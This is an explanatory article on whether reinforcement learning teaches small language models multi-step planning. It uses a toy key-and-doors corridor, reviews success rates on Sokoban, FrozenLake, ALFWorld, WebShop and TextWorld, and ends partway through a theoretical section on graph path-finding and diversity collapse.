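# Can a language model learn multi-step planning from reinforcement learning in a stateful environment?

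## What planning means for a language model trained by trial and error

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make better attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. Researchers use this method on tasks with a single answer, such as maths problems, and on tasks where the model acts, sees what happened, and acts again, such as games, simulated households, online shops and software tools. The training often greatly raises the success rate of small models, those with up to about 8 billion parameters, on such interactive tasks.

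Learning to plan is only one of several reasons a language model's success rate on multi-step tasks can rise. A household task may require finding a mug, washing it and putting it away, in that order, and a model that manages this more often can seem to be thinking ahead even if it hasn't learned to plan.

### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, treats the language model as the policy. The situation is what the model has read so far, and the action is what it writes next.

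The environment is the program the model interacts with. Its state is everything that is true in it at a given moment. An observation is the part of the state that the model gets to see, and a reward is a number that scores what happened. In the word game Wordle, the hidden word is part of the state but not of the observation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes how OpenEnv, an open-source framework for building environments, reduces the interaction to a few commands. One command starts an attempt and another submits an action. The environment returns an observation, a reward and a flag for whether the attempt is over.

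A simple example is a toy environment with a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5. The model's character starts on square 0, where a key lies on the floor. A near door at square 2 leads to a closet, and a far door at square 5 leads out. The key fits both locks but breaks after one use. The model can write *left*, *right*, *take*, *drop* or *unlock*. After each command, the environment prints a map showing the character, the key, the doors and what lies behind them. The reward is 1 for getting out and 0 for anything else.

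A turn is one command and one reply. The quickest way out takes seven turns: take the key, go right five times, and unlock the far door. The task's horizon, the number of actions it needs from start to finish, is therefore seven. The turn budget, the most turns that one attempt may use, can be larger. The full record of an attempt is its trajectory. The near door is a trap. Unlocking it on the fourth turn is a legal move and opens the door, but it uses up the key, so no later move can earn the reward.

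*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model on maths problems where it writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a rule then checks that answer against the known one. The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and early tokens affect later ones, but nothing outside the model's own text changes while it writes. Zhang and colleagues treat such single-turn tasks as decision problems with a horizon of one. In a stateful task, each action helps determine the next state, and training aims to maximise the sum of rewards over the whole attempt, with later rewards usually counting a little less.

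A task can involve tools without being stateful. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a guide to the company's training software, distinguishes tools whose calls are independent from environments that keep state between turns. A calculator, for example, returns the same sum whatever the model asked it before. The corridor does keep state, because *unlock* on square 5 ends the task if the character holds the key and otherwise does nothing.

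### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. For the corridor, someone would record good seven-turn trajectories, and training would raise the probability of every token in them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't need that network because it uses the group's average as the baseline.

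*DeepSeekMath* puts SFT and GRPO in a common form. In both, the update for a token is a coefficient times the direction that makes the token more likely. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so training only ever pushes the examples up. In GRPO the coefficient comes mainly from a quantity known as the advantage, which can be negative:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts the corridor eight times and gets out twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has one of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

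These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the full group size, as in *TreeAdv* (2026). Dividing by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54. Some researchers, including Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25 for the same eight attempts. With the division, a lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, while four successes get +1 each. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that dividing by the standard deviation can produce disproportionately large updates for very easy and very hard tasks. With any of these methods, if every attempt in a group fails or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

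When the only reward is for the final result (an outcome reward), GRPO crudely gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If one of the two successful attempts wandered right and back left before picking up the key, those extra moves also get +1.73. If a failed attempt took the key, went right twice and used the key on the closet, its first three moves get −0.58, even though the best solution starts with the same three moves.

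The method works better than this suggests because the mistakes partly cancel across the group. If all eight attempts begin with *take*, the increases and decreases in that move's probability roughly cancel. Unlocking the near door occurs only in failed attempts, so its probability only goes down. Over many groups, training can pick out the move that mattered even if nothing in the process predicts where a move leads. An outcome reward favours whatever is correlated with getting out, whether or not the model looked ahead.

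Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit. One approach is to use process rewards, which score individual steps, where someone can supply them. Feng and colleagues instead look for states that recur across a group of attempts and compare what followed from the different actions taken there. In the corridor, their method would collect every moment when the character stood on square 2 with the key in hand, and compare the results of *unlock* and *right*. This gives a much clearer signal about the choice that matters, but the signal could strengthen a reflex just as well as a plan.

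### What counts as planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning for a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without a built-in simulator of the game. The agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence how it acts.

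In the corridor, a model forms plans if it represents "key, then far door" and "key, then near door" somewhere, whether in written reasoning or in the network's internal activity. It evaluates them if it predicts that the first ends outside and the second ends with an open closet and a broken key. The plans influence its actions if the character walks past the near door because of that prediction. A model that writes out a good plan but acts without using it does not qualify. A model that follows one memorised route without predicting the outcome does not qualify either.

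Predicting consequences takes a world model, which is knowledge of how actions change the state. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually reserved the word "planning" for agents that consult an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues still require the agent to predict consequences, but they allow any means of doing so. Their definition is otherwise close to established usage. Classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead from the current state to a goal, and neuroscientists describe it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so using a world model during training to improve a policy that then acts without looking ahead does not count.

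The definition of planning doesn't require success. A model that plans may still end up in the closet because its world model is wrong, while one with the right reflex gets out every time without planning.

Work on language models often uses the word more loosely. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, define the task of agent planning as generating a sequence of executable actions that takes the environment from its initial state to one that satisfies the goal. That is a reasonable description of a task. But on this usage any model that gets out of the corridor has planned, and a higher success rate just is better planning. The interesting question has disappeared. (The word has yet another use in Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, who ask whether a network settles on a later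 word early and steers the words before it accordingly, as a poet might with a rhyme. Their question is about text and not about the states of an environment.)

### Four explanations of a higher success rate

Suppose a small model gets out of the corridor in 10% of attempts before GRPO and in 50% after it. What changed?

A higher success rate may reflect only better format competence, the ability to produce output that the environment can parse and execute. Suppose that before training, the base model writes usable commands in just 20% of attempts and picks the far door in half of those, so it succeeds 10% of the time. If training makes every attempt usable but the model still picks the far door half the time, success rises to 50% even though the model is no better at choosing doors.

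This could happen in real training runs. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) measured the share of valid attempts while training models on simulated household tasks and a simulated web shop. That share rose sharply and levelled off within the first steps of training. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already has some grasp of what such tasks mean but little practice with the exact syntax for tool calls, so the early updates mostly teach it syntax. They score validity and correctness separately, and any study of planning should do the same.

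Success rates also depend on abilities other than syntax and planning. In a scheduling environment described in the Agentic AI Foundation's article, success was roughly 90% when tasks gave explicit calendar identifiers and roughly 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. The difference lay in working out which calendar the request referred to.

A second explanation is a learned habit, a rule that maps familiar situations to actions without predicting consequences. "Take the key, pass the first door, unlock the second" is such a rule, and it always works in the corridor. Psychologists have contrasted habits with goal-directed behaviour for decades. According to *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, consequences drive goal-directed behaviour, while the situation itself triggers a habit, which is less flexible but takes less computation.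 Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, think the two are probably ends of a spectrum, and there is little reason to expect a sharper division in a language model. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Wordle with written reasoning switched off improved by repeating itself less and guessing correctly more often, though it could not win consistently. Avoiding guesses that have already failed is a useful habit that doesn't require predicting consequences.

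Or the model may have become better at recovering from errors. It makes the same first choices as before, but after a mistake it recovers where the base model would have kept trying the same thing. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw reinforcement learning produce a rule of this type, "after the default fails, try the other tool", in tiny models that played puzzles about tools and obstacles. A model that learned the rule usually applied it to every obstacle at once, which makes it much more general than a memorised route. In the corridor, recovery can help a character that has walked the wrong way or dropped the key, but not one that has snapped the key in the closet door.

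The remaining explanation is that the model now plans: it compares where the two doors lead and acts on the result. All four explanations can be true of one training run, with syntax improving first and the rest later, so the useful question about any particular gain is how much of it each one explains.

### Changing the corridor

In the original corridor, a reliable habit and a plan produce the same seven commands, so watching the agent there can't distinguish them. The way to tell them apart is to change something after training. Psychologists do this with outcome devaluation, in which they train an action that earns some outcome, make the outcome worthless, and see whether the action stops, as a goal-directed one should. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes the same experiment for AI agents, for example by telling the agent that the outcome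 no longer has value.

Three changes are enough for the corridor.

- **The exit moves.** The way out is now behind the near door and the closet behind the far one, and the map shows this.
- **The far door needs a red key.** The red key lies in the closet behind the near door. The old key still opens the near door, but it will not turn in the far lock, so trying it there does no damage.
- **The tester forces a mistake.** In the original layout, once the character has taken the key and reached square 1, the tester replaces the model's next two commands with *drop* and *right*. The character now stands by the near door with the key one square behind it.

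The table gives the number of turns each explanation predicts. In the last column, the count starts when the model regains control. The prediction for recovery assumes the trained habit plus a rule for what to do after a lock fails to open.

| What the model learned | Original corridor | Exit moves | Red key | Forced mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format competence | Valid commands, door by coin flip | Valid commands, door by coin flip | Gets out only by luck | Gets out only by luck |
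| Habit | 7 | Fails, key spent on the closet | Fails at the far lock | Fails at the far lock |
| Habit plus recovery | 7 | Fails, key spent on the closet | 16 | 14 |
| Planning | 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

A planner uses the red key to open the closet on its way down the corridor. A model that relies on recovery walks to the far door, finds that the key won't turn, goes back for the red one and returns. Both get out with a budget of 20 turns, but only the planner gets out with 12. A success rate reported without the turn budget can therefore hide the difference between planning and recovery.

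Moving the exit is the weaker test of the two layout changes because it changes where the reward is but not what the actions do. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains for the psychological experiments, a learner can store a summary of which states tend to follow which, combine it with the reward's new location, and choose correctly without simulating anything. The red key is a stronger test because it changes what the actions do, which makes the stored summary wrong.

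A forced mistake can distinguish planning from recovery by when the model turns back for the key. A planner turns back at once because it predicts that the far lock will not open without the key, while a model that only recovers well finds this out at the lock. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a real version of this test in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They inserted a wrong action, then compared a 4-billion-parameter model's moves from the resulting state before and after GRPO. The trained model chose better moves than the base model after such errors, but not across ordinary states, which is roughly what the recovery explanation predicts. The test depends on which mistake is forced. If the tester in the corridor had forced *unlock* at the near door, every row of the table would read "fails", and the test could not distinguish planning from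 recovery.

These tests are not conclusive, because a model may have learned more complex habits than the one in the table. A model that follows the rule "carry the key to whichever door the map marks as the exit" passes when the exit moves. If it also follows the rule "if you have no key, go to where it lies", it handles the forced mistake in seven turns, as a planner would. Only the red-key test distinguishes these two rules from planning, and a third rule about red keys would let the model pass that too. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* draws a similar conclusion about devaluation tasks. They are simple enough to have many solutions, so behaviour alone reveals little about which one an agent uses, and the evidence has to come mainly from interventions inside the agent.

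Failure is also ambiguous. A model that plans might still walk past the closet because it has never encountered a red key and does not connect it with the far door. This, at least, is easy to check by asking the model beforehand which key opens which lock.

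## Success rates from training small models in games and simulated tasks

Most training studies report how often a model succeeds before and after reinforcement learning in one of a few standard environments. Few move the exit or force a mistake after training. How well a success rate measures planning depends heavily on the consequences of a wrong move, since a model that recovers well from mistakes can appear to plan when those mistakes are reversible.

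### Five environments and their irreversible moves

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid, which the model receives as rows of symbols. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there, and the puzzle can no longer be solved.

In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal. Stepping into a hole ends the attempt, while walking into a wall does nothing. On slippery ice, the player moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side, so a good choice can still end in a hole. Some researchers turn off slipping for training, as Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) did in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*.

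ALFWorld simulates a household in text. Its six task types involve finding an object, then either examining it under a lamp or putting it somewhere, sometimes after washing, heating or cooling it. The model learns what a cupboard holds only by going to it or opening it. Most actions have an opposite (take and put, open and close), and a command that makes no sense in the current state just returns "Nothing happens." Mistakes therefore mostly waste turns, and the usual limit is 50.

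In WebShop, the model searches an online shop with about a million products for an item that matches a request. It can always go back to an earlier page, but buying something ends the attempt. TextWorld generates text adventures with a chosen number of rooms, objects and steps. The player can undo opening, taking and unlocking, but not eating.

Sokoban and FrozenLake punish a lack of foresight most. They are also the two games in which ordinary reinforcement learning has gained least.

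### Learning the grid games by trial and error

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on both games. In each round of training, the model made 16 attempts from each of eight starting positions. On every turn it wrote some reasoning and then up to five moves, which the environment carried out before returning the new board. An attempt ended after five turns or ten moves. PPO or GRPO then updated the model on the whole trajectory, including the reasoning, and the next round began with the updated model. A small penalty discouraged output in the wrong format.

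Success on Sokoban rose at first and then collapsed, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the echo trap. Their clearest example comes from a one-turn betting game with two options, named Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, the model gave varied reasons, based on what the names suggested, for expecting one option to pay more. After 150 training steps, it wrote nearly the same sentence every time, saying it would pick Dragon but giving no reason.

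Some warning signs appear before the collapse. As attempts become alike, so do their rewards, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. In one PPO run on FrozenLake, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't fall until about step 90. The size of the updates then jumped suddenly, and recovery was unlikely after that.

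The main remedy was to train only on the starting positions where the model's results varied most. On FrozenLake with PPO, discarding the quarter of positions with the least varied results delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and discarding half prevented it. The stabilised method also removes the penalty for drifting from the original model and allows larger increases in a token's probability.

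Models trained with the stabilised method still played poorly, with success rates of 20.3% on Sokoban and 21.8% on FrozenLake. These were modest gains over the same model before training. *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose code builds on RAGEN, reports rates of 5.5% and 8.1% for the untrained model.

Imitation did far better on Sokoban. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 solutions from breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of moves, shortest first, it solved 74.6% of Sokoban puzzles and 23% of FrozenLake ones. This suggests that performance on Sokoban was limited more by what trial and error could find than by the network's capacity. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model plans, because the search program did the looking ahead and the model may have just learned patterns in its solutions.

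Sokoban success rose from 12.1% when the model could make one move per turn to 33.6% with six, then fell to 22.3% with seven. The paper attributes the rise to room for planning. But with one move per turn and five turns, the model gets only five moves in total, too few for some puzzles, so part of the rise may come from the larger total number of moves.

The written reasoning contributed little on Sokoban. It shrank from about 307 tokens to 90 over training, and a model trained without any scored 20.7% against 21.5%. In one successful attempt the model wrote about pushing the target, which is impossible, and solved the puzzle anyway. (The follow-up, RAGEN-2, describes a related failure called template collapse, in which the reasoning stops depending on the situation.)

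### Reading the board and predicting the next one

A model may score low on grid games because it can't read the board, rather than because it plans poorly. When the board is written as a string of symbols, the square above the player appears several characters earlier. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 163.9 on Sokoban boards and 6.0 on ALFWorld's descriptions. Adding the coordinates of the player, the box and the target in words lowered the Sokoban figure to 19.6.

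SPA adds those coordinates and also teaches the model to predict states before reinforcement learning begins. The model first plays the game, describing the current board and the board it expects after its moves. A program replaces both descriptions with the true boards. The model then trains on the corrected transcripts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with PPO.

SPA's best-known results are increases in success rate from 25.6% to 59.8% on Sokoban and from 22.1% to 70.9% on FrozenLake. The lower figure in each pair is for a model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table also shows results for the untrained model and the intermediate step.

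| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 22.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with coordinates | 52.7% | 27.6% |
| SPA: state prediction first, then the same with coordinates | 59.8% | 70.9% |

On Sokoban, coordinates account for 27 of the 34 percentage points that SPA gains over ordinary training. They also account for most of the gain when state prediction is added first, since state prediction alone reaches 36.3% and coordinates then add about 23 points. The untrained model did no better with coordinates (15.7%), so they helped the model learn rather than simply making the game easier to play. On FrozenLake, state prediction accounts for most of the gain, 43 of the 49 points.

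The control experiments are good evidence that accurate predictions matter. Removing the boards from what the model had to learn eliminated the benefit. Training on the model's own uncorrected descriptions gave a 39.2% success rate on Sokoban, worse than skipping that training stage, and training on transcripts of random moves gave 20.2%.

That is evidence for a better world model, which is one ingredient of planning, but it is weaker evidence for planning itself. The corrected transcripts contain only one predicted outcome per turn, so they never show the model comparing two routes, and no experiment tested whether altering a prediction changed the move. Prediction also didn't improve play by itself. After fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the success rate on Sokoban was 8.3%, half that of the untrained model.

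Two other results suggest that the skill is narrow. A model trained with SPA on small one-box puzzles solved 0.9% of larger puzzles with two boxes. The rules of pushing are the same in both, so a model that used them to search ahead might have solved more, although the larger puzzles also need longer solutions. The Sokoban-trained model scored 15.9% on FrozenLake, slightly less than the untrained model.

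State prediction has also helped in environments that the model can already read. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two exercises to reinforcement learning on ALFWorld and WebShop, using trajectories the model was already producing. In one, the model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. In the other, it names the action that led from one observation to the next. The weight of both exercises gradually falls to zero during training.

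Wang and colleagues report that with these exercises, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 77.4% on ALFWorld and 67.0% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% when trained with GRPO alone. The untrained model scored 4.1% and 5.2%, so most of the improvement came from GRPO. Each result averages three runs. The ALFWorld runs had a standard deviation of nearly four points, so the 4.6-point gain there could be luck, while the 10.2-point gain on WebShop is less likely to be.

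Nearly all of the ALFWorld gain came from two task types. Success at cooling an object rose from 59.7% to 76.8%, and success at placing two objects rose from 53.5% to 71.9%. Placing two objects is the longest task, so its gain is consistent with better planning. But cooling takes no more steps than washing or heating, which improved by only 0.5 and 3.8 points, so task length can't fully explain the gains.

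Successful attempts also took fewer turns, which the ENVRL researchers attribute to a better grasp of what actions do. They may be right, but some of the gain could come from avoiding commands that fail, which a model also learns to recognize when it learns to predict "Nothing happens." The main text doesn't report the rate of invalid or repeated actions, which would show how much of the gain this explains.

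### Harder worlds, demonstrations and rewards for single steps

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) varied the size of TextWorld games while keeping the quest at four steps. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version.

| Game | Before training | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 17% | 88% |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 7% | 68% |
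| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 8% | 54% |
| 8 rooms, 12 objects | 3% | 51% |

Adding objects lowers success rates more than adding rooms does. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that tracking objects over many turns is harder than navigating.

These are large gains, but the instructions supply much of the plan. In one example game from the paper, the instructions list the steps in order: take a keycard from a case, unlock a chest with it, open the chest and take out a calendar. The model doesn't have to work out the sequence, but it still has to phrase the commands and, in larger games, find things.

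The trained model also won more often when it had spare turns. The base game takes at least four steps. The model won 55% of games with a budget of 6 steps, 73% with 8, and 88% with 16. The budget also applied during training, so these figures reflect both what the model learned and how much time it had to correct itself.

Demonstrations greatly reduced the number of attempts a model needed to reach a similar score. A model that imitated 60 solved games and then trained on 400 attempts of its own won 85% of base games, while a model trained without demonstrations won 88% after 5,000 attempts. On a harder game with an eight-step quest, which neither model had trained on, the model with demonstrations won 59% of the time and the one without won 12%.

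Wang and Ammanabrolu's figures only weakly support their conclusion that reinforcement learning is essential for harder games. A model trained only to imitate 100 demonstrations won 55% of the harder games, and the model that combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning won four more of the 100 test games. Among models trained on 40 demonstrations, adding reinforcement learning lowered the score on the harder games from 51% to 44%.

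They also tested process rewards, with a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 29% on another set of TextWorld games. With PPO, the model reached 41% when rewarded only at the end and 58% when rewarded at nearly every step, but stayed at 29% when rewarded about every three steps. With RLOO, which compares attempts with one another, it reached 55% under either of the more frequent schemes, so the benefit seems to depend on the algorithm. The benefit is also poor evidence that the model looks ahead, since rewards for single steps can just as well train it to react only to the current situation.

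### Invalid actions and loops

A model can succeed more often by wasting fewer turns, even if its choice of moves doesn't change. Suppose a model in the corridor always chooses the right move but phrases only some commands correctly, and an unusable command uses up a turn but has no other effect. The model has ten turns and needs at least seven usable commands to get out. If each command is usable with probability 0.68, it gets out in about 60% of attempts. If the probability is 0.82, it gets out in about 91%.

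Those two probabilities come from an experiment by Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), reported in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice with PPO, using identical settings and the same sequence of games, once with a small penalty for repeated observations and once without. The penalty applied whenever an observation repeated one from earlier in the same attempt. In ALFWorld every failed command returns the same message, so the model was penalized for every failure in an attempt after the first. These are the results after 100 training steps, in rooms of the kind seen in training.

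| Measure on ALFWorld | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Commands that were valid | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Commands per attempt | 33.8 | 30.3 |
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Different places visited | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Attempts in which the model found the object | 76.6% | 87.5% |

About a third of the first model's commands were invalid, even though the prompts list every valid command. Multiplying the second and third rows gives about 23 valid commands per attempt without the penalty and 25 with it. The penalised model did better with roughly the same number of valid commands, so the penalty improved its choice among valid actions.

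Part of that gain came from better searching, since the model visited more places and found the object more often. But once it had found the object, it also finished the task more often, in 66% of attempts compared with 51% for the unpenalised model. Loops explain at least some of this difference. In one game that required cooling a mug, both models picked up the mug by the third step. The penalised model finished in eight steps, while the other kept issuing commands to go where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens."

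As with the failed guesses in Wordle, avoiding such repeats may be only a habit. The comparison also uses a single run of each kind, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The paper's main results show a larger gap, with PPO reaching 94.0% with the penalty and 54.4% without it, but that gap is less informative because the 54.4% comes from Feng and colleagues and not from a matched run.

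Invalid commands almost disappear later in training. Dupty and colleagues compared their fully trained model with one they trained using Feng and colleagues' method. The first model had a success rate of 95.3% and the second 89.1%. Validity can't explain the difference, because 97.4% of the first model's commands were valid, compared with 98.0% of the second's. Repetition may explain it, since 8.7% of the first model's steps repeated an earlier observation, compared with 16.7% of the second's.

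*RAGEN* reports that a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on Sokoban wasted fewer moves than GPT-4o, a far larger model with no training on the game, but chose worse moves and solved fewer puzzles. 79.2% of the small model's moves were effective, meaning that they changed the board, compared with 70.0% of GPT-4o's. The small model solved 20.7% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 27.7%.

Some studies use a score that combines gains from better planning with gains from fewer invalid actions. Dilkes and colleagues report that their trained 3-billion-parameter model beat a 72-billion-parameter one by 50% on FrozenLake. They measure performance by total reward, which subtracts 0.5 for each invalid action, so some of the lead may come from making fewer invalid actions.

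Success rates also depend on whether the model sees a list of valid commands. Wang and Ammanabrolu provide no list, and their base models scored zero on ALFWorld. Imitating 300 demonstrations raised success to 47%, and reinforcement learning on all six task types then raised it to 74%. GRPO reaches a similar 72.8% in *ENVRL*, but only Wang and Ammanabrolu's model also had to discover which commands it could use.

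### What a success rate can show

A higher success rate shows that a model has become more useful at a task under a given prompt and turn budget. Attributing the gain to better choices would require controls that these comparisons mostly lack. The simplest is a player that picks randomly among valid moves, which would show how much of a 20% score on a small grid is luck. Another is a model trained only to issue valid, non-repeating commands, with no reward for finishing the task. If it matched the fully trained model, planning would explain little of the gain. Neither control would show whether individual moves on FrozenLake got better, which would require comparing the two models at identical states.

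Success rates can rule out some explanations when mistakes in the environment can't be undone. SPA's 59.8% success rate on Sokoban is the most demanding result here. The puzzles vary, so the model can't solve them by memorising a single route, and it can't free a box once it has pushed it into a corner. After the full course of state-prediction training, the model averaged only 6.4 moves per attempt, which leaves little room for aimless moves.

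The model could still get much of that score from a simple habit, without planning. On a board with one box, getting behind the box and pushing it towards the target works whenever no wall is in the way. This habit fails on boards where the obvious push traps the box and the player has to take a longer route. The success rate on those boards would be much better evidence of planning than the overall rate, but Chen and colleagues report only the average over all boards.

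## What mathematical analysis says reward training can teach about finding paths

In a small enough artificial world, researchers can list nearly everything a model has learned, which they cannot do for Sokoban or a simulated household. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path in a directed graph, where each node is a state and each one-way edge between nodes is a legal move. Its theorems explain how rewards can teach a model routes that nobody demonstrated, but they also suggest that a model can learn those routes without learning to look ahead.

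### A world of signposts

The main experiments use a random graph of 100 nodes, where each possible edge exists with probability 0.15. The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with only one layer. Each node is one token. Given a source and a target, the model writes a path node by node. Training uses about 20% of the connected source-target pairs, with ten random demonstration paths for each. The other pairs appear only in the final test.

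A perfect player needs an adjacency table, which lists the graph's edges, and a reachability table, which lists which nodes can lead to which others. From the current node, the player moves to any neighbour that can reach the target, and repeats. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced this set-up, proved that a one-layer transformer can store both tables and follow this rule.

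The rule always works, but it isn't planning by the definition used for the corridor, because the player doesn't form a sequence of future moves or compare outcomes. The theorems therefore describe how well training teaches the player which move to make from each position.

The central assumption is that the model's scores for the next node depend only on the target *i* and the current node *j*. Measurements of attention, which show which tokens the trained network draws on, roughly support this. The main proofs treat each score as a separate adjustable number, like an entry in a table, although a network could in principle compute the scores by looking ahead.

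### Copying demonstrations and copying successes

Let N(i, j, k) be the number of times that a demonstration with target *i* goes from node *j* to node *k*. SFT that fits the data perfectly gives each next node the probability

P(k | i, j) = N(i, j, k) / Σ N(i, j, k′)

where the sum covers every possible next node k′. SFT penalises the model for giving a low probability to a demonstrated step, and the total penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies. If no demonstration with target *i* leaves node *j*, the model's output there can be anything.

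Policy gradient is the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. Its loss for a path is the reward times the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss for that path. If the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 for any other, invalid paths add nothing to the loss, so the training is equivalent to SFT on the model's own correct paths. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, so it makes invalid paths less likely too. The important difference from ordinary SFT is that the model keeps generating new training data.

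A graph with five nodes shows why this matters. Its edges are A→B, B→E, A→C, C→D and D→E, so there are two routes from A to E. Every demonstration from A to E goes through B. Other demonstrations go from A to D through C, or from D straight to E.

| Target | Current node | Next node after a perfect SFT fit | Valid next nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | B | B or C |
| E | B | E | E |
| E | C | Anything | D |
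| E | D | E | E |
| D | A | C | C |
| D | C | D | D |

The model can already get from B to E, although that pair was not in training, because B was a stop on a demonstrated path to E. It can't yet get from C to E, because no demonstrated path to E passes through C. The demonstrations do contain C→D and D→E, but SFT in this theory doesn't join them.

Suppose SFT stops just short of a perfect fit, so that at A, heading for E, the model still picks C 5% of the time. At C it guesses, and picks D one time in five. The path A, C, D, E occurs in 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of attempts, so 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including it. When it occurs, it receives the reward and acts as a new demonstration. D is the only continuation from C that can succeed, so its probability there rises with every success. The model eventually learns to travel from C to E, a pair it never trained on.

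If SFT had fitted the demonstrations perfectly, the model would never have picked C, and exploration would have found nothing. The gain therefore depends on which choices the base model still occasionally makes.

In the 100-node experiments, more SFT on the same demonstrations steadily lowered test accuracy, while policy gradient raised it.

### Losing the alternatives

Policy gradient can also make a model stop producing good paths. In the same experiments, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the variety of its paths kept shrinking. By the end, 100 samples for a given pair produced only one distinct path. Test accuracy fell as the variety shrank.

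Chance is enough to cause this diversity collapse. Suppose two next nodes are equally good and the model picks each half the time. It samples one, succeeds, and makes that choice more likely. With a step size of 1, the probabilities go from 50:50 to 73:27 in favour of whichever node came up. Neither node has an advantage on average, but every possible update moves the model away from an even split. Wang and colleagues prove that once the model makes no errors, its expected distance from an even split never decreases:

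KL(U ‖ P_t) ≤ E[KL(U ‖ P_{t+1})]

Here, U gives each valid next node equal probability, P_t is the model after *t* updates, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

This result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO, which makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds. But *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that GRPO can lose variety earlier, while some attempts still fail. For two correct solutions with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the expected change in log(P₁/P₂) is proportional to P₁ − P₂, so the ratio tends to shift further toward the more common solution. GRPO also rarely samples uncommon solutions. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in under 8% of groups of eight attempts.

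Lochab and colleagues also added a penalty for favouring some correct answers over others, and tested it on maths problems using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On one contest benchmark, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rose by up to 10 percentage points. The problem therefore isn't confined to one-layer models, although the maths problems were still single-turn tasks. In the five-node graph, if the model collapses onto B before it first succeeds through C, it never learns the way from C to E.

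The usual remedy is KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from the base model. With a penalty of strength λ, training settles where each next node that keeps any probability has

P(k) ∝ P_base(k) × exp(p(k) / λ)

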